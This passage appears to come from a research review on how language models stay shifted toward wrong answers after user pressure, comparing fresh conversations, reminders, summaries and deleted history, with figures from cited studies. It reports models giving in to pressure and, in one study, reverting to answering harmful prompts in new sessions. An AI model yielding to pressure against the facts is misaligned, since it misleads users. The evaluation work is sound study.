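The simplest alternative to a reminder is to start a new conversation. Shnaidman compared the two approaches across 14 combinations of model and test, using a strict standard for restoration. Asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure met the standard in 2 combinations. A retraction by the user also met it in 2, and so did a system-level reset instruction where the model supported one. Asking the model to check its answer met it in 3. Replacing the history with a neutral summary met it in 11, rebuilding the facts of the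 task in 12, and removing the pressure completely in all 14.

The fresh conversation was almost guaranteed a perfect result, because it contained nearly the same text as the clean reference. The weak results for verbal repairs are more informative, but the strict standard does not register partial recoveries. Under pressure, Qwen2.5 7B assigned the wrong answer a probability of 0.971 on the harder test. A request to ignore the pressure lowered this to 0.343, while the probability in a clean conversation was 0.081. The recovery fraction is about 0.71, but the model still did not count as restored. For the four models with detailed figures, the fraction ranged from 0.20 to 0.99.

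Deleting the user's most forceful messages reduced the lasting effect, but only deleting all the pressure nearly eliminated it. In five combinations where the pressure had left a large effect, the hysteresis gap averaged 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the most forceful message, 0.278 without the two most forceful, and 0.001 without any of the pressure. The deleted text also included the model's own replies, so the experiment can't separate their influence from the user's. It also tested factual answers from small models, so the results may not hold for an assigned role in a larger model.

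Adding a block of trusted evidence after the pressure worked well with the whole history in place. Average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary request to ignore the pressure. Shnaidman built the evidence from the test's reference answers, so the model could find what it needed in the latest text, much as the coding models could after the identity reminder.

Starting a new conversation also removes any correction the user has made and restores the model's default behaviour, including its faults. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots reproduce the discourse of perpetrators, every model accepted criticism of its harmful answers within the same session. In new sessions, the four models that had rarely refused the prompts still answered at least 99% of them.

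A full test should include copies of the conversation with scheduled reminders, a fresh conversation, and a fresh conversation with a neutral summary. It should compare progress on the task as well as behaviour, because a model in a fresh conversation may behave better but have to repeat work. The summary's effect should also be tested later in the conversation. Shnaidman measured the first answer after the summary, whereas Ding and colleagues found no reliable reset after another 100 steps of coding.

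The survival curve can help set the reminder schedule. If 90% of conversations go ten turns without relapsing, a reminder every ten turns would leave about one in ten to relapse before the next reminder. A shorter interval would reduce that share but insert more text. The experimenter would still have to test the schedule, since a fifth reminder may work less well than the first, and scores can rise and fall between reminders, as they did for the simulated students.

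A fresh conversation is also the best baseline for measuring how well the reminded model resists renewed pressure. Even a fresh copy will probably fail under the same pressure, because the original model did. If the fresh copy lasts ten turns and the reminded model lasts three, the reminder has restored the behaviour but not the original resistance.
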